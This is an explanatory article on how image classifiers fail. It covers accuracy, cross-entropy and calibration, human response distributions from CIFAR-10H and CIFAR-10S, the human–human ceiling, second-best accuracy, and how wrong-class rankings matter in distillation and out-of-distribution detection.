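# Whether classifiers make human-like mistakes, and why it matters how they fail

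## What a classifier outputs and what accuracy leaves out

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph "cat", "dog" or "truck", mark an email as "spam" or "not spam", or choose one of four possible answers to an exam question. Researchers usually judge classifiers by accuracy, the share of inputs they get right. Those who study human-like errors also examine whether a classifier's mistakes resemble the ones people make on the same material. A person who misjudges a blurry photograph of a cat will probably say "dog". A classifier may answer "dog" or "truck", and its accuracy is the same either way.

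Most of the ideas and measures come from image recognition, and two collections of labelled photographs appear throughout the literature. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many as specific as a single breed of dog. CIFAR-10 has ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), and its images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so some are hard for anyone to make out.

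### From scores to ranked guesses

Modern image classifiers are neural networks, large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers inside them. Training adjusts those numbers on labelled examples until the outputs fit the labels. For each new input the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little by itself. A function named softmax converts the whole set of logits into probabilities:

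$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$ and $q_i$ is its probability. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to one. Suppose a photograph yields logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck. The exponentials are about 54.6, 20.1 and 1, which sum to 75.7, so the probabilities are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

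Sorting the classes by probability gives a ranked list of guesses: cat, dog, truck. The top class is the model's prediction, and its probability is the model's confidence. The confidence can change while the prediction stays the same. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) uses a version of softmax that first divides every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, which is normally 1. With $T = 2$, the same photograph gets probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, so the model is much less confident but the ranking is unchanged.

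Top-1 accuracy is the share of inputs for which the most probable class is the correct one. Top-k accuracy counts an input as right if the correct class is among the first k guesses. A model that ranks a cat photograph "dog, cat, truck" is wrong by top-1 and right by top-2. The yearly ImageNet competition used top-5 accuracy. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, report that a network named AlexNet won in 2012 with a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 25.8% for the previous year's winner, and that the best error rates later fell below 1%. Top-k accuracy still ignores which wrong classes the model guessed, so "dog, cat" and "truck, cat" are equally right by top-2 for a cat photograph.

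### Labels, cross-entropy and calibration

Any such score compares the model's output with a label. A hard label puts all the probability on one class, so the label for a cat is 1 for cat and 0 for everything else. A soft label spreads the probability over several classes. If seven people in ten see a cat in a blurry picture and three see a dog, its soft label could be 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Benchmarks nearly always supply hard labels, which record either the most common human choice or the decision of whoever built the dataset.

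Accuracy compares only the top guess with the label. Cross-entropy uses the probabilities as well. For a label with probabilities $p_i$ and a model with probabilities $q_i$ it is

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i,$$

and lower is better. Against a hard label every term but one vanishes, and what remains is $-\log q$ for the correct class. The model that gave the cat 0.72 scores 0.33 (with natural logarithms); a model that gave it 0.10 would score 2.30. So cross-entropy does register how confident a model was in the right answer. It does not register where the rest of the probability went, as Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, point out. A model with 0.27 on dog and 0.01 on truck scores 0.33, and so does a model with those two numbers swapped.

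In principle, a model could learn the whole distribution from hard labels. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, cite the standard result that expected cross-entropy is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. If pictures of a certain blurry kind were labeled "cat" seven times in ten and "dog" the other three, a model could learn those probabilities from the hard labels alone. Benchmark labels mostly do not vary like this, because every such picture gets the majority label and the minority answers are discarded. Peterson and colleagues therefore argue for going back to the individual human answers, and they collected about fifty judgments for each CIFAR-10 test image.

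Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of 100 predictions that a calibrated model makes with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Researchers measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

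Better accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. Guo and colleagues compared a small, older network design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the small network's confidence was about right. During one training run, error on the test images fell from 29% to 27% while cross-entropy on those images got worse. The network picked the right class more often, but its probabilities became less trustworthy. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) identifies several later families of networks that are both highly accurate and well calibrated. Calibration in its usual form concerns only the top guess, so a perfectly calibrated model could rank the other classes in any order.

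All these scores depend on the test inputs. An input is out-of-distribution when it differs systematically from the model's training data, as a line drawing does for a network trained only on photographs. Peterson and colleagues built an out-of-distribution test set by filling CIFAR-10's classes with unfamiliar members, such as zebras under "horse" and gazelles under "deer". Networks with ordinary hard-label training averaged 83.5% on the normal images and 49.4% on these. The definition is hard to apply to people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that humans have a lifetime of visual experience rather than a finite, controlled training set, so it is unclear which images should count as out-of-distribution for them.

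### How equally accurate models differ

Two models can have the same top-1 accuracy but differ in which inputs they misclassify, which wrong class they choose, and how they rank the other classes. An invented example with four photographs and three classes shows all three differences.

| Photograph | Model A's ranking | Model B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | cat, dog, truck | cat, truck, dog |
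| Blurry cat | dog, cat, truck | truck, dog, cat |
| Dog in shadow | dog, cat, truck | cat, dog, truck |
| Distant truck | dog, truck, cat | truck, dog, cat |

Each model gets two photographs right, for a top-1 accuracy of 50%. Only model A recognises the dog in shadow, and only model B the distant truck. Both fail on the blurry cat, with different answers. Both recognise the clear cat, but model B has "truck" as its second guess. (Top-2 accuracy does separate them here, at 100% for A and 75% for B.)

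Real models show the same thing on a larger scale. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, combined pairs of ImageNet classifiers so that, where the two disagreed, the more confident one's answer was generally used. ResNet-50, a standard network, was right on 76.5% of images, and ALIGN, which had learned from images paired with text, was right on 75.5%. Together they reached 83.4%, which is possible only because each was right on many images that the other missed. Across 82 models, the more the training differed, the less the errors overlapped. Changing the training data reduced the overlap most, and restarting the same training from new random numbers reduced it least. A network trained on image–text pairs did better on man-made things, while ResNet-50 did better on nature.

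Models with nearly the same error rate can give different predictions for individual cases, which the literature on auditing automated decisions calls "predictive multiplicity" (*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, 2026). If the classifier screens loan applications, an applicant's result may depend on which of several similarly accurate models the lender picked.

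The amount of disagreement between equally accurate models varies a great deal, though. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) reports that ImageNet consists mostly of images that all the tested models get right or all get wrong. All thirteen networks misclassified many of the same images, which would happen with very few images if their errors were independent. The networks were variants of one design, so the result fits the finding of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues that similar training produces similar errors. It also means that a comparison on a standard benchmark may depend on a fairly small set of images that some models get right and others get wrong.

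Two networks can do poorly on much the same images and still give different answers to them. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) compares a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, two networks with different architectures that both score 85.5% on ImageNet. It checks sixteen factors that make an image hard, such as an unusual pose or poor light, and mostly the same ones were hard for both networks. The networks differed clearly only on unusual styles and on objects partly hidden by a person. But the ConvNeXt was better calibrated, and when an image combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, the transformer answered with the shape more often.

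A measure that records only whether each answer is right or wrong can't show whether two models make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, in which two models are wrong on every question but never give the same wrong answer. Such a measure would treat them as identical. Comparing the models' choices of wrong class requires looking at the inputs on which both fail. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) does this for 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce agreement only a third of the time, so the wrong answers are far from arbitrary, though they still differ between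 models in about 40% of these cases.

Accuracy gives some indication of how bad a classifier's mistakes are. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) sorts the errors of more than 900 models into types and finds that the share of severe errors drops markedly as top-1 accuracy rises. It is therefore reasonable to expect milder mistakes from a much more accurate model, but the trend does not help choose between two models with the same accuracy.

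Unlike the other two properties, the ranking of the remaining classes can matter even when the model is right. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good network assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but one many times larger than it assigns to "carrot", and the ratio between the two is evidence of how the network generalises. Peterson and colleagues found CIFAR-10 images on which people and a leading network agreed about the most likely class but differed systematically over the others. Rankings can also be compared on every image, while wrong answers can be compared only where both models are wrong, which is just 1% of images for two models that are each 90% accurate and make independent errors.

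### Predicting single responses

The idea that averages are too coarse a test is older than neural networks of this kind. In 1964 the hearing researcher David Green argued for what he named "molecular psychophysics". Psychophysics relates physical stimuli to what people perceive, and experimenters commonly averaged a listener's answers over hundreds of trials. Green held that a model of perception should predict the answer to each stimulus. He called this development "as inevitable as the development of more quantitative theories" (quoted in *FastACI*, Osses, Le Bagousse and Varnet, 2025).

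Less than a decade later, Ahumada and Lovell carried it out. They asked listeners whether a burst of noise contained a faint tone, then related each answer to the exact noise in that trial, which revealed a pattern that the percentage of correct answers could not. Energy at the tone's frequency made listeners more likely to answer "yes", while energy just above or below it made them more likely to answer "no".

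Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) point out in *Beyond accuracy* that Green also predicted that accuracy would stop being a good criterion for comparing models of perception once the models became advanced enough. Image classifiers had reached that point by 2019. Peterson and colleagues wrote that year that accuracy was levelling off close to perfect, and in the data that Geirhos and colleagues used, people and networks both scored around 96% on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues responded by proposing error consistency, a measure of whether two deciders fail on the same inputs. Near-perfect scores make even that comparison difficult, because two systems can look alike on easy images just by making few errors. Xu and colleagues conclude that a serious test needs harder images.

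Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish between matching the overall human success rate, which is a loose requirement, and predicting how people respond to each image, which is a much stricter one. Testing the stricter requirement takes a record of people's answers to each image, which a benchmark with one hard label per photograph does not contain.

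## Human answers as the standard of comparison

A human response distribution gives the share of people who chose each class for a given input. If 51 people look at the same picture and 36 call it a cat, 13 a dog and 2 a deer, the shares are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. Researchers can train a model with these shares as a soft label, or use them to score a trained model.

### Collecting the answers

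The standard collection of human answers is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson and colleagues built from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each person $1.50 for about 15 minutes of work. After some practice, each participant classified 200 images, twenty from each of ten classes. For each image, they clicked one of the ten class names arranged around it, as quickly and accurately as possible but with no time limit. The positions of the names varied between participants so that a habit of clicking in one corner would not favour any class. An obvious image appeared every twenty trials as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. The remaining 2,557 people gave 511,400 answers, with an average of 51 and at least 47 per image.

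Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 by 32 pixels, small enough for people's answers to vary. People make very few errors on sharp photographs of clearly different objects, so fifty answers to such a photograph would nearly all be the same. CIFAR-10 also contains many pictures near the boundary between two classes, while the curators of other datasets tended to keep only good examples. The test set was small enough to collect answers for every image, and researchers were still using CIFAR-10 to develop leading classifiers.

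The experiment showed participants each image enlarged to 160 by 160 pixels with smoothing, so they did not see exactly what a network receives. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) acknowledge in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* that enlarging the images this way removes some of the ambiguity.

Even so, people disagreed little about most of the images. The most popular class received 95.44% of the answers on average, according to *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020), and Peterson and colleagues found most of the uncertainty in about 30% of the images. An average score over the whole set therefore mostly reflects easy images, so some later work, such as *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), also scores models separately on the images with high disagreement.

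### Asking people how sure they are

When people label an image by choosing a single class, their answers don't record how unsure they were. Collins and colleagues give the example of an image that everyone thinks has a 51% chance of belonging to one class and a 49% chance of belonging to another. Everyone would choose the first class, so the distribution of answers would show complete agreement.

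CIFAR-10S records how probable people thought different classes were for 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 test images, most of which had high disagreement in CIFAR-10H. The 248 participants, all in the United States, named the most probable class for each image they saw and gave it a percentage. They could add a second class with its own percentage, and they ticked any classes that the image definitely did not show. If someone gave truck 70% and automobile 20%, the remaining 10% was split equally among the classes that the person had not ruled out. The label for each image is the average of about six such answers.

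This method needs fewer people but more total time. An answer took a median of 32 seconds, against 1.8 seconds for a click in CIFAR-10H, so six people spend a total of 192 seconds on an image, about twice as long as 51 people spend clicking. The method could still be worthwhile in medicine, where experts are hard to recruit. Participants put the official CIFAR-10 class first 84% of the time, against 95% in CIFAR-10H, but the two figures are not comparable because the images in CIFAR-10S were mostly hard ones. A more basic problem is that two people may mean different things by "50%".

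In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) showed 480 people images of handwritten digits and asked them to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. They did not ask for percentages because psychologists have found that people are bad at estimating their own certainty numerically. They asked about each digit separately, rather than having people tick everything that applies on a list, because survey research shows that people tend to tick the first plausible option and give the others little thought.

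In one version of the scoring, "yes" counts as 1 and "unsure" as 0.5, and each person's scores are then scaled to add up to one. Someone who answers "yes" for 7 and "unsure" for 1 contributes 0.67 to 7 and 0.33 to 1. The image's distribution is the average over about six people. Anyone who rejects all ten digits counts towards an eleventh class, "not a digit". CIFAR-10H has no such option, so a participant who could not tell what a picture showed still had to choose one of the ten classes.

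The scaling can also erase doubt. If a person is unsure about 7 but rejects every other digit, 7 still gets the full weight, as it would if they were certain.

### Scoring a model against the distribution

The cross-entropy formula, $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, works unchanged for human answers, with the human shares as $p_i$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose people's answers to a blurry picture of a cat are 0.70 cat, 0.25 dog and 0.05 deer, and three models give the following probabilities.

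| | Cat | Dog | Deer | Truck | Loss against the hard label "cat" | Cross-entropy against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | – | 0.75 |
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 1.19 |
| Model C | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 2.07 |

For model A, the sum is 0.70 × 0.22 + 0.25 × 1.90 + 0.05 × 3.22, or about 0.79. Model B has the same first term and ties with model A when scored against the hard label, but its lower probabilities for dog and deer raise its sum to 1.19.

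No model can score below 0.75 on this picture. That is the entropy of the human answers, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, and a model reaches it only by matching the human shares exactly. Subtracting the entropy from the cross-entropy leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is 0.05 for model A, 0.45 for model B and 1.33 for model C, and it would be zero for a perfect match. Cross-entropy measures how surprising the next person's answer would be, on average, to someone who relied on the model's probabilities. The divergence is the part of that surprise caused by the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the human answers. The rest is the entropy of the human answers, which is the same for every model on a fixed set of images, so the two measures always rank models in the same order.

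Model B's 0.15 on truck doesn't directly affect its score, because nobody answered "truck" and that term is zero. Model B does badly only because that probability is missing from dog and deer, and it would have scored the same with the 0.15 on horse. Cross-entropy measures how well a model covers the answers people give, but not how strange its other guesses are.

Model C has by far the best loss against the hard label and by far the worst against the human answers, because it assigns almost no probability to the labels chosen by the three people in ten who did not say "cat". A milder version of this happened with real networks. Peterson and colleagues tested eight networks after ordinary training, and Shake-Shake had the lowest cross-entropy against the hard labels, at 0.09. A Wide ResNet did worse on the hard labels, at 0.14, but better against the human answers, at 0.46 compared with 0.60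 for Shake-Shake.

Swapping $p$ and $q$ in the divergence would make model A's score infinite, because the model gives truck a probability of 0.01 and the human share for truck is zero. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore use the human distribution as the reference.

### What disagreement between people stands for

Shares of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 could arise in several ways. The picture might be ambiguous, leaving every participant unsure which class to choose. Or seven people in ten might be certain that it shows a cat while the others are certain that it doesn't. Some answers may be misclicks. CIFAR-10H can't distinguish the first two cases because each share combines single answers from different people.

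CIFAR-10S gives some indication of how far disagreement between people follows individual doubt. Collins and colleagues found a correlation of 0.596 between the entropy of its distributions and that of the CIFAR-10H distributions for the same images, which accounts for only about a third of the variation. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because the sample consisted mainly of disputed images and had only six people per image. However, CIFAR-10S does not measure private doubt alone. It averages over several people, and the instructions also told them to consider how 100 other workers might respond. Each participant saw two images twice, and the researchers found no significant change in their answers, which suggests that the doubt was not just momentary.

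Pavlovic and colleagues found that doubt and disagreement did not always occur together. For some digits, nobody chose "unsure" but the answers still differed, which they attributed to careless answering. For others, several people were unsure, yet all pointed to the same digit. They also tested whether handwriting conventions, which vary between countries, particularly for 1 and 7, led to real differences in people's answers. They recruited participants in France, Germany and the United States but saw no notable regional differences. Region therefore seems to matter little for digits, but it may matter more for tasks in which culture plays a larger role.

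Slips are a serious problem on images with slight disagreement. In *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026), the median entropy among CIFAR-10H images with any disagreement is 0.1705, the value produced when two people out of 49 choose the same minority class. So on about half of the disputed images, the evidence of ambiguity comes from one or two answers. If people misclicked on 2% of trials, there would be about one stray answer per image.

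The attention checks reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) describes them as one of several controls that kept CIFAR-10H's human error rate from becoming excessive. But each participant saw only about ten checks, so a person could misclassify two obvious images and stay in the data. It is much safer evidence when several people choose the same wrong class. If 2% of clicks were slips spread evenly over the wrong classes, three or more would land on the same wrong class in only about one image in 500.

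A picture's appearance also doesn't always reveal what it is a picture of. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, point out that the makers of CIFAR-10 found their photographs by searching the internet for the name of each class, then shrank them. The official labels therefore behave as if someone had assigned them to the full-size photographs. The CIFAR-10H participants saw the shrunken versions, so some of their disagreement comes from detail lost in the shrinking.

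The share of people who choose an image's official label is not the probability that the label is right. Ushio and colleagues show this using the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. If each image in a set had a 0.9 chance of belonging to one class and a 0.1 chance of belonging to another, even the best classifier would be wrong on a tenth of them. Ushio and colleagues merged CIFAR-10's classes into two groups and calculated the Bayes error as if the human shares were true probabilities. The result was higher than the 0.05% error rate of an existing vision transformer. No classifier can have an error rate below the true Bayes error, so the human shares can't be true probabilities.

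A model that perfectly matched the distribution of human answers would reproduce how people see small, blurry pictures. That is the right target for testing human likeness, but a model further from it can still be better at naming the object in the original photograph.

### How precise fifty answers are

The shares for any single image are rough estimates. If a fraction $p$ of all people would choose a class and $n$ of them answer, the standard error of the observed share is

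$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a CIFAR-10H image with 51 answers, a share of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.04. If five of the 51 people choose "dog", the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.04 to 0.21. With six single-choice answers, the standard error would be 0.12, which is one reason researchers with few participants ask each of them for more than a single choice. Halving the standard error in CIFAR-10H would take about 200 answers per image.

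Estimates of how often people give an answer are least certain for rare answers. If one person in fifty would call a picture a deer, there is a 36% chance that none of 51 participants will. A zero in CIFAR-10H therefore does not show that nobody would give that answer. The order of two small shares is also unreliable, since three votes against two could easily have come out the other way. This limits any measure that ranks people's less common answers.

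Averages over many images are far more reliable than results for single images. A model's cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the human shares, so overestimates on some images and underestimates on others tend to cancel over 10,000 images, as long as the model was not trained on the same human answers it is tested on.

Estimates that depend on the share of people giving each answer in a more complicated way can be consistently too high or too low. For example, a limited sample misses rare answers, so it tends to make people look more unanimous than they are and the measured entropy comes out slightly too low. For the equivalent bias in the Bayes error, an earlier formula gave an upper limit of 0.557 with 50 answers per image, and a bias that large would make the estimate worthless. Ushio and colleagues' formula lowers the limit to 0.00276 for the two-group version of CIFAR-10, because most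 images are far from the boundary between the groups and cause little disagreement.

### The human–human ceiling

Nobody can predict other people's answers perfectly, so a model's score needs to be compared with how much people agree with one another, which is called the human–human ceiling. To measure this ceiling for response distributions, researchers can split the participants into two groups and score how well each answer's share in one group predicts its share in the other.

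In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) compare networks with people on six benchmarks. For one of these, CIFAR-10H, they report a cross-entropy of 0.55 nats between independent groups of observers. They call this an empirical ceiling that reflects "irreducible inter-observer disagreement". Lower cross-entropy is better, so if the disagreement were irreducible, no model should get below 0.55.

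Models had already done so seven years earlier. Peterson and colleagues trained their eight networks further on human answers, then tested them on images kept out of this extra training. The networks scored between 0.26 and 0.35. Three had scored below 0.55 even before training on any human answers.

The explanation is that the minimum cross-entropy is the entropy of the human answers, not 0.55. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* reports an average entropy of 0.1475 for a random fifth of CIFAR-10H. Chang Ortega and colleagues note in their appendix that cross-entropy and divergence differ only by this entropy. Subtracting it from their figure of 0.55 leaves a divergence of roughly 0.4 between one group of people and another. Disagreement over the images therefore accounts for only about 0.15 of the 0.55, and the rest must come from using the shares of answers from a limited group as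 a prediction.

That remainder cannot be traced exactly because the appendix defines the scores for models but does not give the calculation for people, the size of the groups, or the treatment of classes that nobody in a group chose. These choices can change the result a great deal.

If 5% of people call a picture a deer, a group of 25 has a 28% chance of containing no one who gives that answer. When that group's answers are used to predict another group's, the predicted probability of "deer" is then zero, and the cross-entropy is infinite if even one person in the other group says "deer". To get a usable score, researchers have to replace the zero with a small number. If 5% of the other group say "deer", that answer adds 0.23 to the score when the replacement is 0.01, and 0.46 when it is 0.0001. Another common remedy is to add one imaginary answer to each of the ten classes. With 25 real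 answers, this raises the score from 0 to 0.30 even on a picture that everyone calls a cat.

A trained network has an advantage over such a group, whose prediction rests on its own few answers to one picture. Each network that Peterson and colleagues tuned had learned from about 460,000 answers to 9,000 other pictures. It could therefore give "dog" a moderate probability and "deer" a small one for a blurry picture of a cat, even if no one in a particular group had chosen either. This means a network can predict a new group's answers better than another group's raw shares do, even if it is no more human-like than the people in those groups.

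The 0.55 figure therefore describes how well one limited sample of people predicts another under one unstated procedure. A model that scores above 0.55 predicts people less well than that sample does, but a score below it has no special meaning. Even quite weak models score close to 0.55. The networks in *Same Target, Different Basins* learned from only 8,000 images, none of them from the usual CIFAR-10 training set, and the networks trained on soft labels scored between 0.54 and 0.59.

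This kind of ceiling would be more useful if researchers reported the group sizes and how they treated zeros, and scored the model and one group of people against the same second group. The entropy gives a limit that doesn't depend on these choices, although the lowest achievable score is slightly higher because no model can predict the random variation in a particular sample. With the limit at 0.15 nats, the best tuned network scored 0.26, about 0.11 nats from a perfect match. Before it learned from human answers, it was about 0.45 nats away.

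## Why the order of the guesses matters

In the example of the blurry cat, models A and B both give "cat" a probability of 0.80, but A gives dog 0.15 and B gives truck 0.15. If we learn that the picture does not show a cat, we divide the other classes' probabilities by their total, 0.20, so that they add up to one. Each model's second guess then becomes its top guess, dog for A and truck for B, each with a probability of 0.75.

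The first guess can also fail because the picture gets worse. Model A's logit for cat exceeds its logit for dog by ln(0.80/0.15), or about 1.67. If dimmer light lowered the cat logit by more than that and didn't change the other logits, model A would answer "dog" and model B would answer "truck". Real changes to a picture shift the other logits too, so this prediction is sometimes wrong.

### Second-best accuracy

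Peterson and colleagues introduced second-best accuracy to measure this part of a model's output. It is the share of images on which the model's second most probable class is also the second most common human answer:

$$\mathrm{SBA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[m_2(x_n) = h_2(x_n)\right]$$

Here $m_2(x_n)$ is the model's second guess for image $x_n$, $h_2(x_n)$ is the second most common human answer, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The second most common human answer for the blurry cat was "dog", so model A scores 1 and model B scores 0.

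Top-1 and top-5 accuracy both treat the two models as equal. With ten classes, even random guessing would score 50% on top-5 accuracy.

Cross-entropy against the human answers separates the models, at 0.79 for A and 1.19 for B, but it reflects both the order of the guesses and the model's confidence in them. A model that gives cat 0.997, dog 0.002, deer 0.0007 and truck 0.0003 ranks the classes exactly as people do, yet its cross-entropy is 1.92, much worse than that of model B, which ranks truck too high. Peterson and colleagues offered second-best accuracy as a supplement that is easier to interpret, since the second guess is likely to contribute a lot to the cross-entropy.

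Second-best accuracy counts only the second guess, so a model that ranks the blurry cat "truck, dog, cat" gets full credit. Even though a model that ranks it "dog, cat, truck" has picked the same top two classes as people, it gets no credit. Reports of second-best accuracy should therefore include top-1 accuracy too. Ignoring the first guess rarely causes trouble on CIFAR-10, because good models and people nearly always agree on it.

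Some evidence suggests that second guesses add little. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) gives each photograph a set of acceptable labels and checks models' second and third guesses against that set. These guesses were much less accurate than the first ones, but their accuracy tracked first-guess accuracy so closely that improving the first guess might be enough. However, that test rewards a second guess for being correct, whereas second-best accuracy usually rewards a mistake that people also make. A trend across models of very different accuracy is also weak evidence about how two equally accurate models differ.

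### From ranking to generalisation

The argument that order matters beyond the test set starts from how a network computes its logits. The earlier layers extract features from the picture, and the last layer combines them using a separate set of weights for each class. If a picture of a cat gets a fairly high logit for dog, it contains features that the network counts towards "dog". The ranking therefore shows which classes the network treats as alike for that picture.

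The network uses only these features and weights to classify something unfamiliar. If its features for cats are mostly shared with dogs, it will probably label an odd picture of a cat as a dog. If they are shared with trucks, perhaps because of the backgrounds in the training pictures, it may label the same cat as a truck. Peterson and colleagues suggest that mistaking a dog for a cat may be a sign of better generalisation than mistaking it for a truck, and they consider capturing the similarities between classes a key part of generalising well.

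Both networks classify easy pictures correctly, so accuracy on those pictures can't reveal the difference. Ordinary training doesn't directly control the order of the wrong classes, because cross-entropy against a hard label doesn't depend on it, as *PLD* (2025) also points out. The order is a by-product of the features a network needed to get its first guesses right.

The weakest step is inferring behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from similarity, since a ranking on ordinary pictures might not carry over to strange ones. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) makes a similar inference when it proposes predicting a model's performance on unfamiliar data from how far its wrong answers on familiar data are from the right ones.

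Research on detecting out-of-distribution inputs gives more direct support. If a network is very confident that an image shows a dog, but related classes such as wolf and coyote don't also score fairly high, the image is suspect. A method called RankOOD uses this. It trains a network, finds the typical ranking of the other classes for each class, and then trains a new network to reproduce that ranking on every picture of the class. It detects unfamiliar images well but often makes the network less accurate on familiar ones.

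In *Mining the Shadows*, Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues (2026) traced the loss of accuracy to the use of one fixed ranking per class. In one example, the RankOOD network mistook an Afghan hound for a Yorkshire terrier, and its remaining guesses followed the standard list for terriers instead of the content of the picture. Their method trains the new network on the first network's ranking and probabilities for each picture. It was up to 5.3 percentage points more accurate than RankOOD on familiar images. On CIFAR-10, compared with ordinary training, it also roughly halved the share of unfamiliar images that a detector lets through when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

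The order of the wrong classes contains information about whether an input is familiar, and the useful order depends on the picture as well as the class. The rankings in this work came from networks, not people, so although the results support paying attention to order, they don't show that the human order is best.

### What the wrong classes teach another network

The idea that wrong classes carry information comes from knowledge distillation and predates second-best accuracy. In distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large network (the teacher) gives for each picture. Hinton and colleagues describe two handwritten 2s. For the first, the teacher's probability for "3" is $10^{-6}$, a thousand times its probability for "7", which is $10^{-9}$. For the second, the two numbers are swapped. These probabilities show which 2 looks more like a 3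 and which looks more like a 7, but they are too small to have much effect on the student's training.

Raising the temperature solves this. At $T = 20$, a class with an original probability of $10^{-6}$ gets half as much probability as the correct class, and one with $10^{-9}$ gets a little over a third as much. The order is unchanged, but the differences are now large enough to learn from.

Hinton and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors.

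A student could make a gain like this without learning from the wrong classes. *Born Again Neural Networks* (2018) suggests that the teacher's confidence in the correct class may help by giving more weight to some training examples than to others. One way to tell the explanations apart is to scramble the teacher's probabilities among the wrong classes. If the student gains just as much from the scrambled probabilities, the gain can't come from learning which classes are alike.

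Another of Hinton and colleagues' experiments is hard to explain by weighting alone. They removed every 3 from the student's training pictures, but the student still learned about 3s from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. It initially misclassified 133 of the 1,010 test 3s, mainly because its baseline score for "3" was much too low. After the researchers raised that score, it misclassified only 14. They chose the correction that worked best on the test set, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should, but a network can't learn what a 3 looks like from one added number. It couldn't have learned this from reweighting the remaining digits either, unless their labels contained information about 3s.

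Peterson and colleagues object that a teacher's ranking may be wrong. Distillation passes on whatever similarities the teacher has learned, and without an outside standard nobody can tell whether they are right. The averaged predictions of their eight networks had a cross-entropy of 0.41 against the human answers. That was better than any of the eight alone but worse than all the networks they had trained further on human answers. The improvement from averaging is weaker evidence about order than it seems, because averaging also makes predictions less confident, which alone can lower cross-entropy.

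*Parameter-Free Logit Distillation via Sorting Mechanism* (2025) corrects the teacher's ranking when the correct class isn't first. If the teacher puts the correct class third, for example, the method moves it to first place and shifts the two classes above it down by one, so the student never learns from a wrong first guess. The wrong classes stay in the teacher's order relative to each other. A hard label can't correct that order, but human answers can, at least for the few classes that people choose.

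### Order and confidence

A model can have the right order and the wrong confidence, or the reverse. Temperature scaling, the most common way to correct confidence, sets one temperature for all pictures after training. It divides every logit by that temperature, which is positive, so it can change every probability but not the order of the guesses for a picture.

Setting model B's temperature to 2 changes its probabilities from 0.80 for cat, 0.15 for truck, 0.04 for dog and 0.01 for deer to 0.57, 0.24, 0.13 and 0.06. Its cross-entropy against the human answers improves from 1.19 to 1.05 because dog and deer get more probability, but truck is still second.

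Other methods multiply the logits by a matrix, so the new score for dog can depend on the old scores for cat and truck. These methods can change the order of the guesses, including the first. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only method of this linear kind that never changes a model's predictions.

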